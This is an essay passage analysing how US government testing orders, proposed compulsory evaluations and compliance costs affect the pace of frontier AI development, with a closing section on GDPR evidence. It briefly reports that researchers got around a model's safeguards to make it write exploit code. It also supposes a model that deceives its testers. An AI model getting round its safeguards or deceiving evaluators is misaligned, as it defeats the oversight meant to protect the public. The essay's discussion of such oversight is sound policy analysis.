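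Labs now move much faster. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only 42 days before selected partners did, and training may have continued for part of that time. New models also come out in quick succession.

| Lab | Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the lab's previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 49 |
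| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June to about 20 companies, 9 July to the public | 64 and 77 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |

These intervals are shorter than the time it takes to build a model from scratch, because a lab can release several models from one pretraining run and work on successive models overlaps.

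Testing and safety work take up much of the time before a launch, and labs do most of it voluntarily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before that launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic, outside firms and two governments spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports "multiple weeks" of similar work for GPT-5.6.

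A compulsory test can delay a launch by less than its full length if it overlaps with the lab's own tests. If a lab would spend 28 days on its own tests and a 30-day government review starts on the same day, the launch is delayed by two days. But if the government wants to test the finished safeguards, which a lab may still be changing in the last week, the review can't start until the lab is done, and the launch is delayed by the full 30 days.

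### Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute do most of this testing. Labs give them early access to models by agreement, and neither can forbid a launch. Anthropic says it has worked with the US government on such tests for nearly two years.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which would make the American arrangement more formal. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They must then design a framework under which a developer can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. The government can access such a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according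 to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong.

The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section still creates the benchmark a compulsory system would need.

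The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could disrupt testing in Britain. As written, the order leaves labs free to train and use their models during the 30 days. However, the government had already intervened in two launches before officials finished the framework.

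### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version with safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government learned of Amazon's report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users.

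On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19 days.

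In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic argues that the danger was slight because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a stake in that finding, although CAISI also tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns about foreign users.

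The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a procedure for confidentially telling one company that it needs an export licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the department's letter covered all foreign nationals. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but Fable users only exchange text with the model and never see its weights or source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

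Just Security, a law and policy site, had predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. But Anthropic complied within hours, and the dispute ended in less than three weeks. A lawsuit usually takes longer than that, so a government can delay a release for that long even on weak legal authority.

The letter restricted internal use of the models but did not order Anthropic to stop training. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company's foreign employees, like its customers, lost access to both models. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, the industry had recently been trying to ensure that foreign researchers could keep working on the most advanced systems.

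For a rough estimate of the lost research, suppose that 30% of Anthropic's researchers lost access and were 20% less productive with older Claude models, which the order did not cover. Over 18 days, the company would have lost 0.3 × 0.2 × 18, or about one day of research. If 70% lost access and were half as productive, it would have lost just over six days.

The higher figure is almost certainly an overestimate. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, but many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect. Anthropic also lost sales of its newest models during the ban, although customers could still buy its older ones.

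A longer or broader order would be more serious. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the government applied the same rule to every lab, developing frontier models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. On the assumptions above, a year-long ban would set research back by three weeks to four months. If it also covered models still in training, foreign researchers could not work on them, and the delay would be far longer.

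### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, but the government asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group had around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it had "shared" its partners' participation with officials.

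On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on public sale the next day. The government's request had delayed the public release by 13 days. The evidence for this is unusually good, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the day of the limited launch that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. However, OpenAI continued testing during those 13 days and might have delayed the launch anyway if it had found a serious fault.

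The request was about customers' access to GPT-5.6. It did not require OpenAI to stop training or to withhold the model from its own researchers, so there is no reason to think it directly delayed the next model.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, also concludes in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order amounts to de facto licensing.

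A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But both cases better fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement two weeks earlier that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

Conner is right that these launches needed the government's consent in practice. But requiring a licence to release a model hinders progress much less than requiring one to train it. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. They would do so only if they lasted long enough to cost the labs a lot of money, or reached further into the labs' research.

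OpenAI's self-imposed 11-day pause in September stopped more development work than either government action is known to have stopped. Sales continued during the pause, and OpenAI launched its Dots assistant.

| Case | Public access | Training | Internal use | Plausible development delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June–1 July | Suspended for 19 days, except for some Mythos 5 users from 26 June | No order to stop | Foreign staff lost access for 18 days | About 1 to 6 days |
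| GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | About 20 companies at first | No order to stop | No restriction on OpenAI's staff | None directly |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September–1 October | Existing products stayed on sale | Halted for the most capable models | Evaluation halted | Up to about 11 days |

The last figure could be too high if researchers used the time to prepare data or plan experiments. It could also be too low if restarting the runs took several days.

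### How a review's length becomes a delay

Suppose a lab releases a new model every 90 days, and a law adds a 30-day review before each release. If the lab can use the finished model and train the next one during the review, releases that would have come on days 90, 180 and 270 come on days 120, 210 and 300. Each release is 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow, and the lab builds each model as early as it would have without the law.

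The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, a 30-day delay in releases lowers the highest score among public models by about 1.2 points at any given time, which is too little for the statistical methods described earlier to detect reliably.

But if the review also blocks internal use and the lab can't start on the successor without the finished model, each cycle takes 120 days instead of 90. The lab then progresses 25% more slowly, at 90/120 of its former speed. After a year it is three months behind where it would have been, and after two years, six months.

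Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Researchers could fall back on an older model, and some work on the successor, such as collecting data, doesn't depend on the new one. If C is the normal cycle in days, R is the length of the review and w is the share of the review during which the successor really has to wait, then

slowdown = wR / (C + wR).

| Normal cycle | Review | Share of the review spent waiting | New cycle | Slowdown |
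|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | None | 90 days | None, after a single 30-day shift |
| 90 days | 30 days | One fifth | 96 days | 6% |
| 90 days | 30 days | All | 120 days | 25% |
| 63 days | 30 days | All | 93 days | 32% |
| 90 days | 90 days | All | 180 days | 50% |

The 63-day row uses the interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A review of fixed length has a larger effect as labs speed up, because it takes up more of each cycle. The last row shows the effect the draft order's 90-day window could have had if it had also blocked internal use, though both the draft and the final order called the review voluntary.

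Critics of vetting often don't address whether a lab could use its model internally during a review. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that heavy-handed European rules have delayed product launches and that American vetting could slow progress too. A review can easily delay launches, but to slow frontier progress by anything like 25%, it would have to keep the lab's own researchers from using the model. Neither the June order nor the main proposals for compulsory testing clearly do that.

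### Proposals for compulsory tests

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day President Trump signed the June order. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

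Under this plan, the review itself can't delay a launch beyond the deadline, however slowly CAISI works. Independent assessors approved by CAISI would also periodically examine the powerful models that labs use internally and the labs' progress toward AI that improves itself. The assessors would report their findings to CAISI, but labs would not need their permission to continue their research.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a stronger system and compares frontier models to aircraft, which need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. To prevent abuse, he would limit this power to those four areas and add protections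 against political favouritism.

He published the essay on 10 June, two days before a government order withdrew his company's models. Anthropic objected to the order but still said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The delay under Amodei's plan would depend on how long it takes to fix a model that fails testing. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to satisfy the Commerce Department about Fable 5, largely because it could add a new classifier without retraining the model. A model that deceived its testers might need new training, which could take much longer. Even then, unless the law counted internal use as deployment, the government could block only the model's release. The lab could keep using the model for research, including the automated research that Amodei lists among the dangers.

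Congress has other options. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that would combine disclosure, independent audits and security testing. Conner proposes letting the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### Can the evaluators keep up?

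The main practical objection to all these plans is that the government has too few people to do the testing. A former Biden administration adviser, quoted by PYMNTS, said the Trump administration had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

A shortage of testers can turn a short review into a long delay. Suppose five labs each release a model every 90 days, or about 20 models a year in total, and each review occupies one team for 30 days. A single team can review 12 models a year, so eight are waiting by the end of the first year, and the last of them faces a delay of about eight months. Two teams could review 24 a year, enough to prevent a lasting backlog.

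OpenAI's deadline would prevent the long wait, but with a single team, roughly eight of the 20 models would be released before their evaluations were finished. Khan (2026) makes this criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's plan. She argues that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep pace, because the agency can neither block a launch nor extend the deadline.

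OpenAI proposes giving CAISI permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and secure computers before any evaluation becomes compulsory. Amodei would let the government authorise private testers, which could add capacity sooner. Khan doubts that building a private testing industry from scratch is the best choice when there are only about five frontier labs, and thinks government testers might be faster and more independent. Anthropic has offered the government staff and computing power for testing, which would ease the shortage of testing capacity but make the evaluators more dependent on a company they evaluate.

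More staff alone won't make the tests reliable. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward self-improving AI, and that even tests for cyber and biological risks lack common standards. A poor test would produce a misleading report under OpenAI's plan, while under Amodei's it could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Congress could reduce that risk by starting with cybersecurity, where the June order already calls for a government benchmark, and adding the other areas once they have reliable tests.

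## What compliance costs, and whether it favours the leading labs

A rule that makes a lab wait can slow its research without costing any money, but most frontier AI rules now in force instead take up staff time and require audits and legal advice. These rules slow research only if those resources would otherwise have gone into it. The few estimates of compliance costs are crude, but even the high ones are small compared with what a leading lab spends on computing.

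### Official and independent estimates

One of the few official estimates of compliance costs comes from the US Commerce Department. Under President Biden's AI order, since revoked, the department proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every three months. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers used in a Californian impact assessment, each company would spend about $34,000 a year.

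Trade groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, a chief executive, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, 17 to 24 times as much, but she runs a cryptocurrency payments business, not an AI lab. Official paperwork estimates have a poor record, with errors in both directions. AEI cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

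AEI also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed. Their answers for the federal rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used the same method for an early version of New York's RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which it treats as the work of one full-time employee. These figures are guesses, but even the highest would cost a lab less than $1 million if an outside lawyer did all the work at $300 an hour.

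The most detailed European estimate of compliance costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It examines Article 28b, a European Parliament draft stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation. The Future Society assumed that each model would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, and that the model would fail its first external evaluation and need another. It took its cost figures for documentation and quality management from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which had estimated them for high-risk AI systems.

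| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

These percentages understate the burden because The Future Society charged the whole price of the chips to a single model, while a lab uses the same chips for many. Spreading that cost over four models would raise the share for the largest from 0.07% to about 0.26%, which is still very small. The Future Society also wanted tougher rules and published the memo to argue for them. Its figures are a rough guide to the burden of a law that the EU did not adopt.

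The cost of complying with the EU Code of Practice depends on what labs already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the published policies of more than a dozen companies. Where a lab already runs a test, the Code adds only the cost of documenting it for the Commission. But labs may do less than they promise in their published policies, and any that do would have to spend more to comply.

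Funding a new regulator could cost the labs more than their own compliance work. A California ballot proposal would create a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered through fees, assessments and penalties. If five labs split a bill of $50 million, each would pay $10 million, about twelve times the highest guess for the RAISE Act. The Office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment decisions in response.

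### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic did so in its S-1 registration statement of 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 300.

Anthropic says the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens and "affect how and when we develop or release new models" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It also warns that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinising it more closely than less transparent competitors. That would be a disadvantage of candid reporting that counts of staff hours don't include.

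Other warnings concern what officials might do to Anthropic in particular. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists selective enforcement, worse treatment in staff visa decisions, the return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House framework for testing models before release. Most of these have little to do with compliance costs. Unlike a quarterly report to California, export controls and visa refusals could keep researchers from their work, as the June order did with Anthropic's foreign staff.

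Listing a risk factor is weak evidence that the risk will occur. Companies list remote dangers because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out, and the passages Lansing quotes give no probability or cost for any of them. The financial figures in the filing are more useful because they show how large a compliance bill would have to be before it mattered.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and had 5,300 employees at the end of September. It spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate it spends $17.9 billion a year, part of which goes to serving customers. If 64% goes to research, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, research computing costs about $11.4 billion a year, not including researchers' pay.

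By a high estimate, paperwork would cost a lab a little over $12 million a year, or 0.1% of research computing spending. This assumes that the lab releases six models a year and spends The Future Society's top figure of €1.41 million on each, for a total of about $10 million. It also assumes that each of the three state laws requires 2,810 hours of work at $300 an hour, with no overlap. Audits and legal disputes might double or quadruple the cost, but even $50 million would be only 0.4% of research computing spending.

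### From cost to pace

To convert a cost into lost progress, one needs to know how strongly progress responds to resources. Economists call this an elasticity, e: if resources grow by 1%, progress speeds up by e%. When compliance takes a share s of a lab's research resources, the lab progresses at (1 − s)^e of its former rate. For small shares, this simplifies to

slowdown ≈ e × s.

With s = 1% and e = 0.5, progress slows by 0.5%, or about two days a year. An elasticity of 0.5 means that doubling a lab's resources would make it about 41% faster. The 0.5 is an assumption, but a value below 1 is reasonable because a lab that loses some chips will drop its least promising experiments first. The table also shows the result for e = 1.

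| Share of research resources lost | Example | Progress lost per year, e = 0.5 | Progress lost per year, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12 million of paperwork | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.4% | $50 million for compliance of all kinds | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| 1% | More than twice the row above | 1.8 days | 3.7 days |
| 17% | Monitoring that adds 20% to computing needs | 32 days | 61 days |

The last row uses the overhead reported for OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which the company adopted voluntarily. A law that required such monitoring would slow a lab far more than all the reports required by California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers can therefore better judge a bill's effect on the pace of progress by how much computing and engineering it requires than by how many documents it calls for.

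Using each model to help build the next doesn't change the proportional delay much. If every step takes 0.5% longer, so does the whole sequence, and the lab would be about two days behind after one year and nine after five.

The formula can overstate the effect because it counts every dollar spent on lawyers as a dollar taken from research, and a lab that cannot get more chips at any price may not be able to turn that money into more research. Anthropic generated $3.9 billion in cash from its operations in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan, so it could hire a hundred compliance staff without cancelling an experiment. At $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million and make up about 2% of its workforce. If all of them would otherwise have been researchers, the loss would be three or four days a year with e at 0.5. Most would be lawyers and auditors, so the loss would be smaller than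 that.

The formula can also badly understate the effect, because a lab's employees are not interchangeable. Suppose only ten of a lab's 5,300 employees can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They are 0.2% of the staff, so the formula gives a loss of eight hours a year even if the rules take up all their time. But if the required tests add two weeks to every 90-day cycle because work on the next model has to wait for them, each cycle takes 104 days and the lab loses the equivalent of seven weeks of progress a year. Hiring more testers would eventually fix this, but few people have the skills.

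A required approval can delay work even if applying for it costs a lab almost nothing. The American state laws require no approval, so low compliance costs are good evidence that those laws barely slow research. Under a licensing law, low costs would be weak evidence that the law barely slowed it.

### Compliance so far

Cost estimates describe a company that does what the law requires. The early record suggests that some companies are doing less.

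Most of the public evidence on compliance costs in California comes from the compliance documents companies publish. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework before S.B. 53 took effect. It covers risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that sabotage work or escape control. The company already had a voluntary safety policy on similar subjects, so much of the extra work was probably restating existing practice in a form the state could enforce.

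In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide for officials implementing the law, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to settle, among other things, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report is not an audit of the labs. Both decisions affect compliance costs. A five-page framework takes little time to write, while one that specifies the tests for every risk could tie up the people who run those tests. Compliance costs are low today partly because the requirements are still imprecise.

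The European record is more specific because the AI Act requires a public summary of each model's training data. Within days of enforcement starting in August 2026, the research group AIAL had looked for these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39, evaluated 38 of them, and believed another 20 models should have had one. By that count, about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed, though Google covered whole families of models in a single document.

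Most of the summaries received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source without saying which version they used. No company listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the official template calls for them. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the more prominent GPT-5.6 Sol.

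AIAL concludes that most providers are complying only superficially to avoid their real obligations. It reads the law strictly, and some of the gaps may be lawful. For example, if Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI might not have to provide a separate summary. The study covers only this one duty, not the safety tests required of the most capable models.

Fuller disclosure would cost labs more, mainly because of the legal risk. A lab can extract a list of websites from its crawler's records fairly cheaply, but the list could help copyright owners sue. AIAL notes that Reddit has already sued Anthropic over alleged scraping. A lab that feared such suits might drop the contested text from its next training run. A disclosure rule could therefore affect how labs build models, but only if the Commission makes companies disclose more than they have so far.

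American penalties give the largest labs little financial reason to do more. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In early 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 48 minutes. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a lab that a state sued for hiding a dangerous incident would also lose customers. But these fines alone would not make a lab meet a duty that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

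### Does regulation entrench the leaders?

Critics of AI rules often argue that regulation is costly and that it also protects the leading companies. They say that compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for a small firm to bear, and that the leading labs help write the rules and favour ones they can accept. As a result, they argue, challengers give up or never start, and the leaders face less competition.

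The argument that fixed compliance costs favour larger developers has some merit. The Future Society estimates that the developer of a 10^26 FLOP model invests 33 times as much as the developer of a 10^24 FLOP model but spends only 1.7 times as much on compliance. Relative to investment, the smaller developer's compliance costs are therefore about 19 times as high. Privacy law offers a partial precedent, since some markets became more concentrated after the GDPR.

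Legislators have responded to this by exempting small firms. S.B. 53 does so through thresholds for training compute and revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's original bill had no revenue test, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *RTFB* that the bill reached only developers that had spent $100 million on training compute, so the "smaller" companies were a handful of large ones. New York has since adopted California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

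A company takes on many more duties once its revenue passes $500 million, but AEI's highest guess of the hours needed in the first year, priced at $300 an hour, comes to less than 0.2% of that revenue. Few companies would limit their growth to avoid that cost. Europe's rules for AI models have no comparable revenue floor, and their compute threshold is ten times lower, so the argument that fixed costs favour the leading labs is stronger there.

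There is strong evidence that labs influence the rules, but they support some regulation as well as opposing it. Lansing recounts that Anthropic opposed S.B. 1047, the stricter California bill, and endorsed S.B. 53. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company was quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Experts also move between the labs, research groups and government. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, an adviser on it has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the labs' incident reports. The report discloses these moves, which show how few people on either side have the relevant expertise, but not that anyone's advice was biased.

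If frontier laws were a gift to large technology companies, however, one would expect those companies to welcome them. Many did not:

- Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
- The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed S.B. 53 unless legislators amended it, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. Anthropic was the only frontier developer it named among the bill's supporters.
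- One industry campaign group put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

Some of this opposition fits the entrenchment theory. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Transformer names among the RAISE Act's opponents, invests in challengers and would suffer if they failed. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders. A lab can also capture a law by weakening it, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing when it preferred S.B. 53 to S.B. 1047. But a weak law imposes little on any firm, including small ones, so critics who call S.B. 53 toothless can't easily also argue that it keeps out competitors.

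The argument's final step, that compliance costs reduce the number of rivals, is the least convincing for frontier AI because computing is a far larger obstacle. The Future Society estimated that the chips for a 10^26 FLOP model would cost €1.36 billion, nearly a thousand times its estimate for compliance. A newcomer that could raise the money for chips would not be deterred by the cost of compliance, and repealing every reporting duty would not help one that couldn't. Other kinds of rules could still entrench the leading labs. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would barely affect a company that keeps its weights secret, but it might destroy a competitor whose business depends on releasing them.

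### The charge against calls for slower progress

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for labs and governments to pace the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was ahead, was preparing to sell shares, and wanted the government to require tests it already ran. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators working inside a lab could stay independent, because they would eventually apply for jobs there if the lab's staff earned several times as much for the same work.

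*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights cut into their commercial advantage.

Anthropic replies that the measures would bind it too. It told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also said the aim was to keep AI's capabilities from advancing faster than the safety and security practices they need. Amodei argues that commercial competition makes the dangers worse by pushing labs toward a race to the bottom. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

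This answers the claim that pacing would cost the company nothing, but the conflict of interest remains. A leading lab can accept slower progress if the rules also make it harder for others to catch up, and a statement that protects Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits is not a forecast. But the timing of a proposal doesn't show whether it is good. If a lab's tests work, requiring them everywhere may be right even though the lab has a head start. A better check is whether the lab would accept a version that hurts it, such as one with evaluators whom the government pays and the lab cannot dismiss.

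### Why entrenchment and slowing are separate claims

A law can entrench the leading labs without slowing frontier progress, or slow progress without entrenching them. If compliance costs drove out a lab that was always nine months behind, the market would become more concentrated, but the best model would still arrive on the same day. A cap that slowed every lab by 10% would delay the frontier without changing the labs' ranking.

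Losing a strong rival could speed up or slow down progress. If one of five equal labs closed and sold its chips to the others, each of the remaining four would have 25% more computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5, each would progress about 12% faster. They would also stop duplicating some of the closed lab's experiments, and their higher profits could fund more research.

However, competition may be why the labs spend so much. If the remaining labs felt less pressure and each cut its research resources by 20% from the original level, progress would slow by about 11%. The fifth lab's future ideas would also be lost, and one lab's discovery, such as a better way to train reasoning models, often spreads to the rest. A leading lab with less competition might also keep finished models for internal use longer, which would delay releases even if research sped up.

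Both calculations depend on invented responses, so neither shows which effect would be larger. They do show that a critic who argues that a law helps the leading labs needs evidence about how those labs would behave with fewer rivals before concluding that the law slows AI. People who hope that having fewer leading labs would slow AI need the same evidence. Concentrating frontier AI in two or three companies might make it easier for them to agree on a slower pace, but without an agreement it might give each of them more chips.

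## What the GDPR did to data-intensive firms

Estimates of what AI rules cost depend heavily on guesses about how companies will respond. For the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, researchers have years of records of what companies did after it took effect on 25 May 2018. Few of its rules were wholly new, because the EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995. But the GDPR applied directly in every member state and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also required companies to document how they handle personal data, report breaches, and respond to people's requests to correct or delete their data. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU.

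The GDPR is the best-studied natural experiment in technology regulation because its duties took effect on a single day for European firms in nearly every industry, while similar American firms carried on as before. But Johnson (2023) warns in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that suitable control groups are hard to find and that companies complied unevenly. The law also changed what researchers can observe, because a visitor who refuses tracking may be missing from a website's traffic statistics.

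### Data storage and computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studied about 37,000 customers of a large cloud-computing provider. It compared firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones. By the second year of the GDPR, the firms using European data centres were storing about a quarter less data and using about 15% less computing than they would have if their use had changed at the same rate as the other group's.

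The storage figure is a difference-in-differences estimate. The simplified example below illustrates the calculation with amounts invented to reproduce the study's result for one typical firm in each group.

| | American firm | European firm |
|---|---|---|
| Storage before the GDPR | 100 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
| Storage in the second year after it | 200 terabytes | 154.7 terabytes |
| Growth, as a natural logarithm | ln(2) = 0.693 | ln(1.547) = 0.436 |

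Subtracting the American firm's growth from the European firm's gives 0.436 − 0.693 = −0.257. Since e^(−0.257) is 0.773, the European firm stores about 23% less than it would have if it had grown as fast as the American one. The paper reports 26% because it treats the logarithm as a percentage, a common shortcut that exaggerates falls of this size. In the example, the European firm's storage still grew by more than half.

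The real calculation covers 32,690 firms at once:

log(Y) = δ₁ × EU × year 1 + δ₂ × EU × year 2 + firm effect + group trend + error.

Y is a firm's storage in a given month, and EU is 1 for European firms and 0 for American ones. "Year 1" is 1 during the first year after the GDPR took effect and 0 otherwise, and "year 2" is defined the same way for the second year. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as one firm always storing more than another. For the group trend, Demirer and colleagues sorted firms into 110 groups by industry and earlier cloud use, so the regression compares a small European software firm with small American ones. They estimated δ₁ at −0.129 and δ₂ at −0.257, with a standard error of 0.024 for δ₂. The 95% interval for the second year is about 19% to 26% less storage.

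The two groups had followed similar trends in the two years before the GDPR, which supports the comparison. The results also held for start-ups and for firms that used no other cloud provider. But in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review from February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein think the AI boom may explain much of the gap. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while European investment stagnated. If that raised American firms' cloud use, the two trends would have separated in 2018 even without the GDPR, and checking earlier data could not have revealed this.

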